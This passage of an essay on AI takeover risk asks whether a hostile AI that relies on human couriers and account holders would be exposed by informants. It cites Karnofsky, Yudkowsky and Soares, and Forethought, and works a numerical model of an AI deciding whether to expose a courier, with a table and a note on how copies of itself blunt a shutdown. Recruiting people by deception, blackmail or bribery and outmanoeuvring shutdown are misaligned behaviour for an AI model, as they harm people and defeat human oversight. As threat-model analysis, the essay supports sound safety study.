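Some writers on AI risk expect human helpers to be a great asset to a hostile AI. Holden Karnofsky argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined huge numbers of AIs, each about as capable as a person, working together against humanity. They could recruit people through deception, blackmail or genuine promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. The recruits could rent servers and acquire property for an "AI headquarters", which the authorities might find very hard to detect because it would officially belong to people. Karnofsky says the details are speculative.

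He expects scattered incidents and some warning signs, but doubts that they would be enough to stop a takeover, since in civil wars and revolutions people can start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win. If he is right, the 92% chance of an informant matters less than it seems, because a courier's report might get one AI shut down while the others went on recruiting.

Some of Karnofsky's human allies would also be in a better position than the courier, because AIs could give them valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money. People who would lose ongoing profits by talking have good reason to keep quiet, like the businessman in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's bribery model. An AI that could afford it would therefore probably do better to pay its helpers well than to blackmail them, and well-paid helpers might never want to use their files.

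In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 summary. A superhuman system could presumably predict which workers would inform on it and avoid hiring those workers. A Lawfare reviewer objects that the book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

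*AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need human supporters. This implies that needing people normally restrains anyone who tries to seize power, because people can refuse or talk. An AI should face the same restraint while it needs people as couriers and account holders, which is one reason to expect that it would be discovered. The restraint would weaken as robots and other AIs took over their work.

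The human cases fit this argument fairly well. Theuma's tapes and Víctor de Aldama's papers both reached prosecutors because an accomplice wanted a deal. But courts mostly see schemes in which somebody talked, so these cases can't show how often reliance on people leads to discovery. They also don't rule out Karnofsky's scenario, because these accomplices worked for people whom the police could arrest.

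### A worked example with fifty workers

The chance that a report leads to a shutdown affects both whether the AI is likely to be exposed and whether the courier's file protects him. Suppose an AI on its developer's servers has 50 workers who all keep records, and each has an independent 5% chance of informing if the AI leaves him alone. The AI would lose 100 from a shutdown. Exposing the courier when he quits would be worth 10 to the AI as a warning to the others, but he would then be 80% likely to hand over his file.

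If half of all reports lead to a shutdown, the courier has a 40% chance of causing one if the AI exposes him and a 2.5% chance if it leaves him alone. That difference of 37.5 percentage points matters only if none of the other 49 workers causes a shutdown, which has a 29% chance. If a shutdown counts as a loss of 100, exposing the courier adds an expected loss of 37.5 × 0.29, or about 10.8. This is slightly more than the 10 the AI would gain, so it leaves him alone.

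| Chance that a report leads to a shutdown | Chance of a shutdown if the AI exposes nobody | Extra loss from exposing the courier | Does his file protect him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.4 | No |
| 10% | 22% | 5.9 | No |
| 50% | 72% | 10.8 | Barely |
| 100% | 92% | 6.1 | No |

With these numbers, the courier's file protects him only if between about 25% and 60% of reports lead to a shutdown. If the authorities rarely act on reports, the AI can ignore the file, and if they always act, it expects one of its other workers to bring it down anyway and has little left to lose by exposing him. If he were the AI's only worker, even a small chance of a shutdown could deter it, because it would have nobody else to intimidate and there would be no other likely informant.

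These results assume that the AI correctly estimates the risk from its other workers. If it wrongly believes that they will all stay silent, the courier's file deters it more. The results also assume that a shutdown ends everything the AI cares about. If copies of the AI elsewhere reduced its loss from 100 to 20, the extra loss from exposing the courier would never exceed about 2.2, and his file would not protect him in any row.

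The AI's risk of being shut down depends as much on the 5% chance that a worker informs as on the chance that a report leads to a shutdown, because the two are multiplied. If only 1% informed and half of the reports led to a shutdown, the chance of a shutdown would fall from 72% to 22%. But once the AI has exposed a courier, whether it still fears him depends on whether anyone acts on his report. A developer or police force can make that more likely by learning to recognise such reports. If they become good at it, the courier has less reason to rely on his file and more reason to inform before one of the other 49 workers does.
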